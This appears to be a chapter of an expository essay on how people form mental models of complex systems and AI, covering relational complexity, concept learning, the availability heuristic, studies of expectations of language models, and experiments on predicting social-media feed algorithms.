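Juan Pascual-Leone, a developmental psychologist, objected that chunking and segmentation were "theoretical loopholes". If people failed with five variables, this would support the theory, and if they succeeded, its defenders could say that people must have chunked some of the variables. In their reply, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford and colleagues answer that people cannot take interacting factors one at a time, so the structure of a task limits how far anyone can simplify it. They add that they predicted several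 effects of complexity before anyone observed them. But they accept that researchers need a tested account of how people do a task before they can say how complex it is. Researchers rarely know how a user goes about predicting an AI system, so they cannot tell how hard the system is to predict just by counting its factors.

Chalmers and McGonigle objected that people mostly reason step by step and rarely need to relate many things at once. Pigeons trained to choose A over B, B over C and so on will choose B over D without having seen that pair, and nobody supposes they work out the whole order. Halford and colleagues agree that a pigeon needs only a learned preference for each item, and that people also use the easiest method that works. But they reply that such methods suit only a narrow range of tasks. Someone who hears just once that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than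 John has to combine the two statements to put John in the middle.

Later work with similar statements supports these findings. In *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?*, people reasoned from statements such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". Adding a third statement reduced accuracy more when each statement compared two qualities than when it compared one. The time people took showed no such combined effect.

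Sweller suggested that differences in expertise might explain the apparent difference in capacity between older and younger children. Halford and colleagues do not deny that knowledge matters, but they reply that complexity still had a large effect after they had trained children to master every component of a task, especially on the younger ones.

### Learning a rule from examples

People in the graph experiments could see the whole pattern, but someone watching an AI system sees one case at a time and has to find the rule. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied a simple version of this task in 1961. They used eight objects, one for each combination of three two-valued features, and put four of them in a category. There are many ways to choose the four, but they reduce to six types if one ignores which feature plays which part. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV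 and V, which were about equally hard, and type VI hardest.

A spam filter might consider whether a message has many links, an unknown sender and an attachment. A type I rule might block all four kinds of message with many links. Listing those four kinds in full takes twelve terms, three for each. The blocked messages include every combination of sender and attachment, so those two factors make no difference and the twelve terms reduce to one, "many links".

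A type VI rule would block these four kinds of message:

- few links, known sender, no attachment
- many links, unknown sender, no attachment
- many links, known sender, attachment
- few links, unknown sender, attachment

Any two of these cases differ in two features, so no two can be merged by dropping a feature. The shortest version of the rule has ten terms: "many links and either an unknown sender without an attachment or a known sender with one, or few links and either a known sender without an attachment or an unknown sender with one". Going from few links to many always changes the filter's decision, but the other two features determine whether the message is then blocked or delivered. A person who knows only two of the features can predict the decision no better than chance.

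Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* showed that the length of the shortest formula explains the order of difficulty. For types I to VI, the lengths are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. Feldman then tested 41 types of category with three or four features. Participants saw drawings of amoebas sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, for 20 seconds when there were four examples, and then classified each amoeba themselves. They made more mistakes when the formula was longer, and fewer when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in the results.

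The length of a formula also depends on which terms are allowed. Feldman's formulas use only "and", "or" and "not". If counting is also allowed, the type VI rule becomes short: the filter blocks a message when it has an even number of the three features (zero is even). Someone who thinks of the rule this way can apply it easily. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but noted that it came from a restricted domain, and asked how far it would extend to other concepts. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) place the result in a line of research on rules built from simple features, such as "large and red and round", though few people would define "scam" or "pushy" that way.

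### From four factors to a whole message

A language model that filters email responds to hundreds of words, and almost any of them can change the effect of another. "Free" suggests spam next to "prize" but not in "free for lunch on Thursday". People can usually predict what the model will do because they know what a scam is, though they could never do it by deliberately combining all these words.

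This does not contradict the theory, because Halford and colleagues apply their limit only to deliberate reasoning and exclude specialised processes such as vision, which can handle far more information at once. Recognising a familiar kind of message probably also relies heavily on practised processes. A reader who sees at once that an email is a scam only has to relate that single judgement to what the filter will do. If a system combines several concepts, as some social media feeds do, the reader has to relate those concepts, but still not the individual words.

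The concept has the same drawback as the speed on the dial. A person who thinks only "it blocks scams" may predict the filter's decisions well without knowing which change of wording would get a scam through. They would probably do better at forward simulation than at counterfactual simulation.

Some systems match no concept that people already have. A loan model might combine an applicant's income, the age of their bank account, their postcode and the hour they applied, with each factor altering the effect of the others. A bank clerk would have to relate these factors deliberately, and the experiments suggest that this would be near or beyond the limit of what people can do. The experiments did not ask people to predict an AI system, but Halford thought the problem was common at work. In a University of Queensland statement (1998), he described operators who have all the knowledge and skill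 they need but have to integrate too much information in a single decision.

Halford later warned that an overloaded worker may stop or, more seriously, switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. Suppose someone supervising the four-factor spam filter forgets about attachments and treats every message as if it had none. They will expect the filter to block 60 per cent of weekend messages that come from strangers and contain many links, but it will block 90 per cent of those that also have attachments. The supervisor may not notice the omission, and the factors they keep will probably be the ones that come to mind most easily.

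## How does ease of recall shape what people expect of a complex system?

People who use a spam filter probably have an opinion about how often it makes mistakes. Hardly anyone counts the mistakes, so the opinion has to come from the ones they remember, which may be a poor sample. A job offer that landed in the junk folder is much easier to remember than fifty advertisements that the filter rightly blocked.

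### Judging how often by how easily

The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named in *Availability*, is a rule of thumb for estimating how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because people usually recall common things more easily than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

The heuristic requires people to sense how easily examples would come to mind without producing them all. Tversky and Kahneman gave 42 people sets of nine letters and seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from each set in two minutes. With other sets, the same people spent two minutes making words. Across sixteen sets, the average estimate and the average number of words had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. When the task was to list members of a category, such as flowers or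 Russian novelists, the correlation was 0.93. People knew very well which sets of letters were easy, but they overestimated the hardest set and underestimated the easiest. On average, they expected 4.9 words from the hardest and found 1.3, and expected 16 from the easiest and found 22.4.

In the best-known experiment, 152 people judged whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third position, but 105 people chose the first position for most of them. The typical estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people search their memory for words, and that words starting with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

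Another experiment used recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and in the others the sexes were reversed. People who tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the other 20. A separate group said whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. They had just heard the list, but the numbers of men and women differed by only one, so they had little besides ease of recall to judge by.

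Ease of recall also affects which things people believe go together. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which Chapman and Chapman showed untrained people drawings and diagnoses of imaginary patients. People strongly associate suspicion with eyes, and the participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. They did so even when the two went together less often than chance would predict, and the mistake kept them from noticing real connections. Someone who associates spam with bad spelling could watch a spam filter for months and believe it tends to block misspelled messages, whatever it actually responds to. But when Tversky and Kahneman ran their own version with pairs of personality traits, the bias was slight and people's estimates were mostly accurate.

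### More possibilities than anyone can picture

People also use the first few examples they can construct to guess how many there are in total. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median guess was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median guess was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, the first group from a larger partial product (8 × 7 × 6 = 336) than the second (1 × 2 × 3 = 6).

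The shape of a problem can also skew people's estimates by making some possibilities easier to picture than others. In one experiment, people compared a grid with three rows of eight crosses to one with nine rows of two, and said which had more paths from top to bottom, where a path passes through one cross in each row. Both grids have 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹), but 46 of 54 people thought the first had more. The median estimates were 40 for the first grid and 18 for the second. The first grid's paths are shorter, which makes them easier to picture, and eight of them, the columns, are visible at once.

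Anyone who tries to imagine what a complex system might do has a similar problem. A filter that checks twenty yes-or-no features can meet 2²⁰ combinations of them, or just over a million. A careful tester who tries a hundred messages, each with a different combination, has covered about one in ten thousand. These experiments did not test how people judge software, but if people extrapolate there as the students did, the tester will greatly overestimate how much of the filter's possible behaviour the hundred messages cover.

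### Trouble with the letter study

The letter experiment appears in almost every cognitive psychology textbook, but its five letters were an odd selection because all of them are more common in third position than in first. *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* (Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1998) reports Lopes and Oden's objection that 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first position. People who knew only this about consonants would sensibly answer "first" for any of them, and would be wrong about all five of Tversky and Kahneman's letters without having searched their memory for words.

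Tversky and Kahneman had also not measured how easily the words came to mind. Sedlmeier and colleagues measured this in German for letters in first and second position. They gave some students ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in one of these positions, and timed how long other students took to think of one such word. Words that began with the letter came to mind more easily, even for letters that are more common in second position. If people judge frequency by ease of recall, they should have said that every letter is more common in first position.

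In three experiments with 581 students in total, estimates of how often a letter comes first or second in words mostly followed the true frequencies, not ease of recall, although students overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones. In the second experiment, each student judged only one letter. The typical estimates for C, L, N and R, the consonants that usually come second, put the letter first no more than half the time. Even students who had just spent several minutes producing words did not switch to judging by ease of recall.

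These experiments make the letter study weak evidence for the heuristic, though they don't show that the 1973 result was a fluke, because they used another language and another letter position. The experiment with famous names is better evidence, because Tversky and Kahneman measured recall separately and found it biased in the same direction as the judgements. Sedlmeier and colleagues think that people keep a rough running record of how often they meet things, and much research supports them. Someone who has used a filter every day for a year may therefore have a fair idea of how often it blocks newsletters. Ease of recall probably matters more when people have seen few cases, or when a few cases were far more memorable than the rest.

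### The feeling of ease, or what people recall?

People who recall examples easily usually also recall more of them, so the famous names could have misled people in two ways. They may have judged by how easily the names came to mind, or by the names they had recalled. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated these explanations by asking people to describe either six occasions on which they had been assertive, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard, and then to rate how assertive they were. The people who listed twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had found the task difficult.

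If this is right, asking users to list twelve mistakes that an AI system has made could leave them trusting it more than if they had listed three. It also suggests that people should disregard how easy or hard recall felt when they can attribute that feeling to something else. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports an experiment consistent with this, in which 28 students gave the lowest estimates of frequency when they believed that an irrelevant circumstance had helped them remember, and the highest when they believed it had hindered them. But Menon and Raghubir (2003) found in four studies that ease of recall still affected people's judgements even after they had reason to discount it.

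The size of the effect, and how much of it comes from ease, are now in doubt. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined the results of 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced it by up to a third. People's ratings of how easy the task felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. One possible reason for the rest is that people who struggle to find a twelfth example of being assertive also think of times when they weren't assertive.

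Larger experiments have given the effect less support. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), one project repeated twelve experiments with a large, nationally representative sample, and only Schwarz's failed to replicate. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* describes another failed attempt, with 661 participants. The same researchers also ran three studies of eyewitnesses and found that ease of recall had no effect on the witnesses' confidence. A large experiment planned as a direct repetition deserves more weight than an average of many small ones, so the prediction about listing twelve mistakes is shaky. However this dispute ends, people still go by the examples they happen to recall, and these may be unrepresentative.

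### Recalling cases and thinking of causes

"Availability" can also mean whether a factor comes to mind at all. A user who vividly remembers three newsletters in the junk folder may overestimate how often the filter blocks newsletters. If that user has never thought about what time an email arrives, they have no estimate of how it affects the filter.

The first case depends on how easily people recall instances of something they are already thinking about. The second depends on how easily the concept itself comes to mind, which determines whether they consider a hypothesis at all. Popowski and colleagues use the second sense when they make availability one of their conditions for predicting an algorithm. The two problems also need different remedies. Keeping a tally corrects a biased memory for newsletters, but people won't keep a tally by hour of arrival unless they have already thought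 that the hour might matter.

Tversky and Kahneman touched on this second problem at the end of their paper. They suggested that people judge how likely an unusual event is by making up stories that lead to it, and that the event seems likely if a story comes easily. Because people find it hard to follow several interacting factors, "only the simplest and most available scenarios are likely to be considered". Only the obvious factors change in these stories. Once someone has thought of one convincing story, they find it harder to think of others. Tversky and Kahneman didn't test this themselves, but they cited a study in which flood plain managers prepared for losses no greater than those of recent floods.

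### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to organise the possible causes of a failure. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that fails to start. Each version had four to eight branches, such as "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems". They removed branches to find out whether people noticed what was missing.

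Suppose, for illustration, that people who see the full tree blame the ignition for 20 per cent of failures and "all other problems" for 10 per cent. If the ignition branch is removed, "all other problems" should rise to 30 per cent, because faulty ignitions still stop cars. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to such omissions and shared out most of the missing probability among the branches they could still see.

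Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as college students. The mechanics knew that ignitions fail, but the idea didn't come to mind strongly enough while they were looking at a list that left it out. Expertise helps chess masters remember a board because the pieces call up patterns they know, but an expert reading a list has no such cue for an item that is missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability and two other explanations for this error. If availability is the cause, people fail to think of the missing causes. Alternatively, the branches may be ambiguous, so that people file a missing cause under one that remains, as when someone counts a dead spark plug as an electrical fault. Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would make it reasonable to give little weight to "all other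 problems". Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the source of the tree seemed, and separately observed which causes people came up with and how they sorted them into branches. Availability had a broad effect and ambiguity added to it, but credibility explained none of the error.

The short list of reasons that an AI product shows users for a decision is a kind of fault tree. If a spam filter's help page lists "many links", "unknown sender" and "other factors", users will probably underestimate the other factors, even though the page mentions them. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, but that adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Listing "links to shops" and "links to unfamiliar sites" separately might therefore make links seem to matter more, although the filter has not changed.

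### From one answer to the next

Many people now decide what to use a language model for after seeing it get a few things right or wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral philosophy.

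For most pairs of questions drawn at random, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. An answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where expectations would change, and concentrated on those. BERT also learned to predict the changes fairly well, so people must generalise in consistent ways. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer changes people's expectations 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent. For example, when a model correctly answers a basic question about colours, people barely raise their expectations of it in advanced chemistry, but they lower them somewhat when it gets the colours wrong.

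These generalisations can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Suppose a user has a hundred questions of each of these three types. If she correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic, she will give it only the arithmetic questions and get a hundred right answers. If she tries the second on multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all mathematics, she will give it all three hundred questions and get wrong answers to the hundred on single-variable calculus.

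To compare real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. If *b* is the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

A person scores well by being confident about right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when their confidence, *b*, is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent for α = 1 and 99 per cent for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. The table compares GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models they tested, with Alpaca, a much smaller one.

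| Confidence needed | GPT-4 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50 per cent and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. This seems plausible, since someone who sees GPT-4 answer many questions correctly will expect more of it on all questions, including those it gets wrong.

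But the gap at 99 per cent is tiny, and the expectations in this comparison were BERT's predictions of what people would think. The rescaling also makes the score at 99 per cent depend almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong, and hardly at all on how many it got wrong. A model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore have the worst score and still do less harm. The clearer result is that people had too much confidence in every model's wrong answers.

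### Expecting AI to struggle where people struggle

*Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) draws on psychological research to argue that people interpret an opaque technology through their own experience of being human because that is the most readily available template, and that experts have the same tendency. This is availability in the second sense. When an AI system solves hard maths problems, the concept "someone who is good at maths" comes to mind at once, and people expect the system to solve easy problems too.

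Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, compared people's expectations of ChatGPT 3.5 with its performance on 414 problems from school mathematics tests. ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for the average person, but it did no better on problems people found easy than on those they found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones, though their expectations fell only about half as steeply with difficulty as they did for a human test-taker, so they did not treat it exactly like a person. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard one. This is a sensible way to judge a student, but it was misleading for ChatGPT because the problems people found easy were no easier for it.

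Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had people decide sixty times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and showed them the result each time. Half the problems were easy and half were hard. Humans succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 per cent of both. The best policy was therefore to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 per cent of people ended up choosing it for both types, and 55 per cent found the best policy. When it was presented as a "black box", 15 per cent chose it for both and 73 per cent found the best policy.

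Someone with a perfect memory could also have made this mistake, because thirty easy problems, shared between humans and the AI, are too few to distinguish reliably between success rates of 78 and 66 per cent. The mistake also made little difference, since using the AI for everything would succeed 66 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the best policy. Neither point explains why a name and a typing effect made the mistake more common, although the size of that effect is uncertain because the two groups had only 59 and 58 people.

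Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents some mistakes by a real chatbot that gives advice on raising children. Most of the chatbot's answers were very helpful, but the ones shown were all useless. Some were mistakes a person might make, while others were stranger. Asked which car seat to buy, for instance, a chatbot might make the more human mistake of explaining where in the car to install one, or the stranger mistake of recommending a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the more human mistakes, 49 per cent then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles on parenting, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the stranger mistakes. A strange mistake is probably also easier to remember and to tell friends about, although the experiment did not test this.

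### Later predictions, and a result that doesn't fit

People still seem to expect AI to resemble people, although developers have long since replaced the models in these studies. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's average prediction of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf was substantially closer to what people themselves chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people also assume an AI system that is good at one thing will be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

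People can overestimate how much time AI saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), one group predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did the tasks. The first group expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and nothing on easy ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), whose tasks included writing a short thank-you note, also found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Availability, or ease of recall, might explain this, though that is only a guess. People may easily recall the few seconds in which the text appears and forget the time it takes to write the request and check the result.

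*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an AI tool fail at easy tasks discourages people from using it more than seeing it fail at hard ones, and found less of this effect than expected. The experiment showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw mistakes on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw mistakes on hard ones (25 cents), though opinions of AI in general fell slightly more after mistakes on easy diagrams.

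This doesn't necessarily contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants saw a single success or failure before revising their estimate. Anthis and colleagues showed participants all ten attempts in order of difficulty, or in reverse, and then summarised the results, including the percentage of mistakes, so participants had little need to rely on memory or on a comparison with humans. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people need to see clearly what a tool can and cannot do, and that a familiar pattern of mistakes is only one way to show them. For example, people easily predict what a calculator can and cannot do, even though it is far better than they are at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

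## Can people predict a complex algorithm just by watching it?

Social media platforms rarely tell users how they rank posts, so people draw their own conclusions from what appears at the top of the feed. Popowski and colleagues used feeds like these to test whether people can work out an algorithm by watching what it does. According to their ACA theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned, however complicated the program is.

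### One criterion for each step

Popowski and colleagues set one criterion for each of the three steps in building and using a mental model: noticing what a system responds to, combining these observations into one picture, and applying that picture to new cases. They treat these steps as the whole process, which would mean that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets all three criteria.

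Availability affects whether people notice what an algorithm's behaviour depends on. An algorithm is available if the concept behind it readily comes to mind when people see what it does. A feed that ranks posts by likes is available because every post displays its likes and people expect popular posts to rank highly. A feed that ranks posts by how many first-person pronouns they contain is unavailable because hardly anyone reading political posts would think of counting words like "I" and "my", even though the words are visible.

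Compactness affects whether people can combine what they notice. Ranking by writing quality is compact because most people already have a single idea of good writing. Popowski and colleagues made a version that is not compact, which favours either good or bad writing depending on whether a post has more likes than the median post. People understand both quality and likes, but no familiar concept covers the way the effect of quality depends on likes. Some combinations are compact. For example, the discussion site Reddit originally ranked posts by upvotes minus downvotes, which most people can think of as how much readers liked a post.

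The third criterion, which Popowski and colleagues call alignment, is that the person and the algorithm apply the same concept in the same way. It affects whether people's predictions are correct when they apply their picture of the algorithm. It is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals. One algorithm in the study used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to rank posts by how factual they sounded. It meets the criterion because GPT-4o and most people largely agree about what sounds like fact and what sounds like opinion. Another algorithm made the same ranking and then swapped some of the posts at random, so someone with exactly the right idea would still get many of the swapped posts wrong.

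Whether an algorithm meets each of the three criteria depends on the person as well as the program. Popowski and colleagues therefore count a criterion as met if the algorithm meets it for the largest share of the people concerned. In their study, these were Americans with some experience of social media.

### Twenty-five feeds

The experiment had 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms. Each participant saw only one algorithm, so about 50 people saw each. The posts were real political posts from Twitter (now X), with their dates and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

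Participants first studied a feed of twelve posts, six from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could add more posts. They then practised on ten pairs of posts, choosing the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher and finding out each time whether they were right. The test, a form of forward simulation, had 30 more pairs and no feedback. Someone guessing would get about 15 right, and participants earned ten cents for each correct answer above that. Finally, they described how they thought the algorithm worked.

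Five algorithms met all three criteria. Two were simple and ranked posts by likes or by date. The other three used neural networks to rate how toxic, factual or well written a post was. The remaining twenty failed at least one criterion, and every possible combination of passes and failures had at least two algorithms.

Participants were right 85 per cent of the time on the algorithms that met all three criteria, and 54 per cent of the time on the others. Their accuracy was at least 79.6 per cent on every algorithm that met the criteria and at most 61.6 per cent on every one that did not. They were much better at predicting a neural network that detects toxic posts than a program that calculates what share of a post's punctuation is commas, which supports the distinction between computational and cognitive complexity.

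### What the regression adds

These averages leave open whether each criterion helps a little on its own or whether people need all three at once. To find out, Popowski and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the log odds of a correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of being right. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50 per cent. Let *A*, *C* and *G* equal 1 when an algorithm meets the criteria of availability, compactness and concept agreement, and 0 when it does not. Leaving out a very small adjustment for the website that recruited each participant, the result was:

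log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −0.069 + 0.044*A* + 0.177*C* + 0.394*G* + 0.166*AC* − 0.233*AG* − 0.182*CG* + 1.826*ACG*

For an algorithm that meets all three criteria, every term counts and the total is 2.123. This gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^−2.123), or about 0.89. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Criteria met | Algorithms | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 48% |
| Availability only | 2 | 49% |
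| Compactness only | 2 | 53% |
| Concept agreement only | 2 | 58% |
| Availability and compactness | 4 | 58% |
| Availability and concept agreement | 4 | 53% |
| Compactness and concept agreement | 4 | 58% |
| All three | 5 | 89% |

The last figure is higher than the observed average of 85 per cent because it describes a typical participant. People who do badly lower the average by more than people who do well can raise it.

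Only the last term of the equation, the three-way interaction, was statistically significant. Without it, the estimated chance of a correct answer for an algorithm that meets all three criteria would be 57 per cent instead of 89. Meeting all three criteria rather than none multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 9, from 0.93 to 8.4. The paper gives this odds ratio as 6.2, but that is e^1.826, the contribution of the last term alone.

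The experiment gives strong evidence that meeting all three criteria together helps a great deal, but much weaker evidence that meeting only one or two does not help. For example, the coefficient for concept agreement alone is 0.394, with a standard error of 0.257. Within a 95 per cent margin of error, concept agreement alone could raise accuracy from 48 per cent to as much as 70 per cent, or lower it slightly.

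### Right answers from wrong theories

Popowski and colleagues also compared each participant's description with the real algorithm. Participants whose description matched it completely got 97.5 per cent of the answers right, compared with 90 per cent for those with a strong match and 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong. The people who found the right concept may also have been more careful, but they had little trouble applying it, so the hard part was finding the concept.

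The criteria don't pair neatly with the steps, because concept agreement often mattered while people were still looking for a theory, and not just when they applied one, as the pairing assumes. One participant, who saw the ranking by factual tone with random swaps, at first thought correctly that it put news above opinion, but then abandoned this idea and ended up with no theory. Popowski and colleagues describe people as guessing and checking, and a correct guess fails the check when the algorithm executes the concept poorly.

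Only 133 participants had a strong or complete match, and 125 of them had seen one of the five passing algorithms. The paper reports this as 61 per cent of the people in those conditions, but five conditions of about 50 people each make about 250, so the correct figure is about 50 per cent. Even with the most predictable algorithms, half the participants did not really identify what the algorithm was doing. Overall accuracy was 85 per cent, and the half who did identify it were right 90 to 97.5 per cent of the time, so the other half must have been right roughly 73 to 80 per cent of the time.

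A wrong theory often gives the same answers as the right one. Participants who saw the ranking by likes could go by replies, retweets or views instead and still be right about every pair, because posts with more likes also had more of the other three. In the feed that ranked posts by writing quality, choosing the less toxic post would have been right for 85 per cent of pairs. Some overlaps were accidental, as when two people who saw the ranking by first-person pronouns got almost everything right by ranking lower any post that was 15, 16 or 17 days old.

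Someone who predicts the writing-quality feed by looking for rudeness will therefore do well only until it contains many polite, badly written posts.

### The theories people fall back on

When people could not find the right concept, they usually chose a familiar one. Among participants whose algorithm did not use engagement (likes, replies, retweets and views), 44 per cent believed it did. Nineteen per cent wrongly believed the date mattered, 17 per cent thought the feed favoured one side in politics, and 6 per cent thought it favoured controversy.

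The experiment's instructions may have encouraged some of these mistakes by telling participants that the algorithm could use the text and the displayed features, "such as engagement and time posted". People might have mentioned engagement and dates less often without that hint. But the instructions also mentioned the text, and nobody had suggested political bias to participants.

Just over half of all participants (652) had a theory with a single factor, while 339 named two factors and 130 named three. Even among the wrong theories, 49 per cent had only one factor. This is consistent with people preferring theories they can easily hold in mind, although short answers are also less work to type.

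More than 50 people described starting with a simple theory and adding to it when they got practice questions wrong. One began with the date, added engagement after a few mistakes, and then wondered whether political text mattered as well. People with these longer theories rarely said how the factors combined. Another participant thought the algorithm "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. This theory gives no way to choose between a recent post with few views and an older one with many. No single result can prove it wrong either, since some combination of the four factors will fit almost any result.

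A definite theory that is wrong soon produces a clear mistake, while a loose collection of factors can explain every outcome after the fact. Popowski and colleagues suggest that this is why people hold on to vague theories of how real feeds work, and that it can leave them overconfident.

### What people believe about real feeds

Years before this experiment, researchers were already asking people about the feeds they used every day. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. At the time, Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to choose which posts to show, but 25 of the 40 did not know that it left any out. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or did not visit often enough. When the researchers showed participants which posts were missing from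 their feeds, many assumed that their friends had chosen to exclude them.

This is a more basic failure of availability than any in the experiment. Popowski and colleagues told their participants that an algorithm had ordered the feed. Most of these Facebook users had never thought of an algorithm, so they explained its effects by their own habits and friendships, which did come to mind. Of the 15 users who knew about the algorithm, 12 had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others.

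*First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami and others, 2016), a follow-up that also studied 40 Facebook users, identified ten folk theories. Quartz lists them with quotations in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. Several are specific enough to test, such as the theory that Facebook shows people more from friends they interact with, or that plain text reaches more people than a photo. Others are too vague to base predictions on, such as the belief that Facebook is an all-seeing power that nobody can understand. When asked how they would change what appeared in their feeds, participants used only two of the theories, suggesting that they would interact more with certain friends or adjust the settings. Eight participants could not think of any way to change their feeds.

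French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, surveyed thousands of people about the metaphors they use for the Facebook and Twitter feeds, then grouped the metaphors into underlying folk theories. A person's metaphor can show whether they trust a feed, but it seldom lets them predict which of two posts will rank higher.

People give more elaborate theories in interviews, where they have time to explain themselves, than they did in the experiment. For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The interviewer noted each factor that a participant said might influence the feed, and later gave them a card for each one to arrange into a picture of how the feed worked. Most participants had theories with several factors, drawn from several sources. Eighty-nine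 per cent relied on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or read elsewhere.

Differences in method explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that about half of people have one-factor theories. DeVito and colleagues interviewed people for 60 to 90 minutes about platforms they already used, with the factors laid out on cards so that participants didn't have to remember them. The interviewers then offered more cards with factors from earlier research, and one participant ended up with three times as many as before. Popowski and colleagues asked for a written description at the end of a 20-minute task with an unfamiliar algorithm. Still, people in the interviews mostly arranged their cards as a ranked list or a rough flowchart, and a ranked list does not show what happens when two factors conflict.

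Like the valve theory of thermostats, a folk theory of a feed can be useful without being accurate. One student who had moved from India wanted friends there to see photographs of life in the United States. The student noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post, and used more of them. The posts then got more attention from the intended audience. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough", whether or not it is technically correct.

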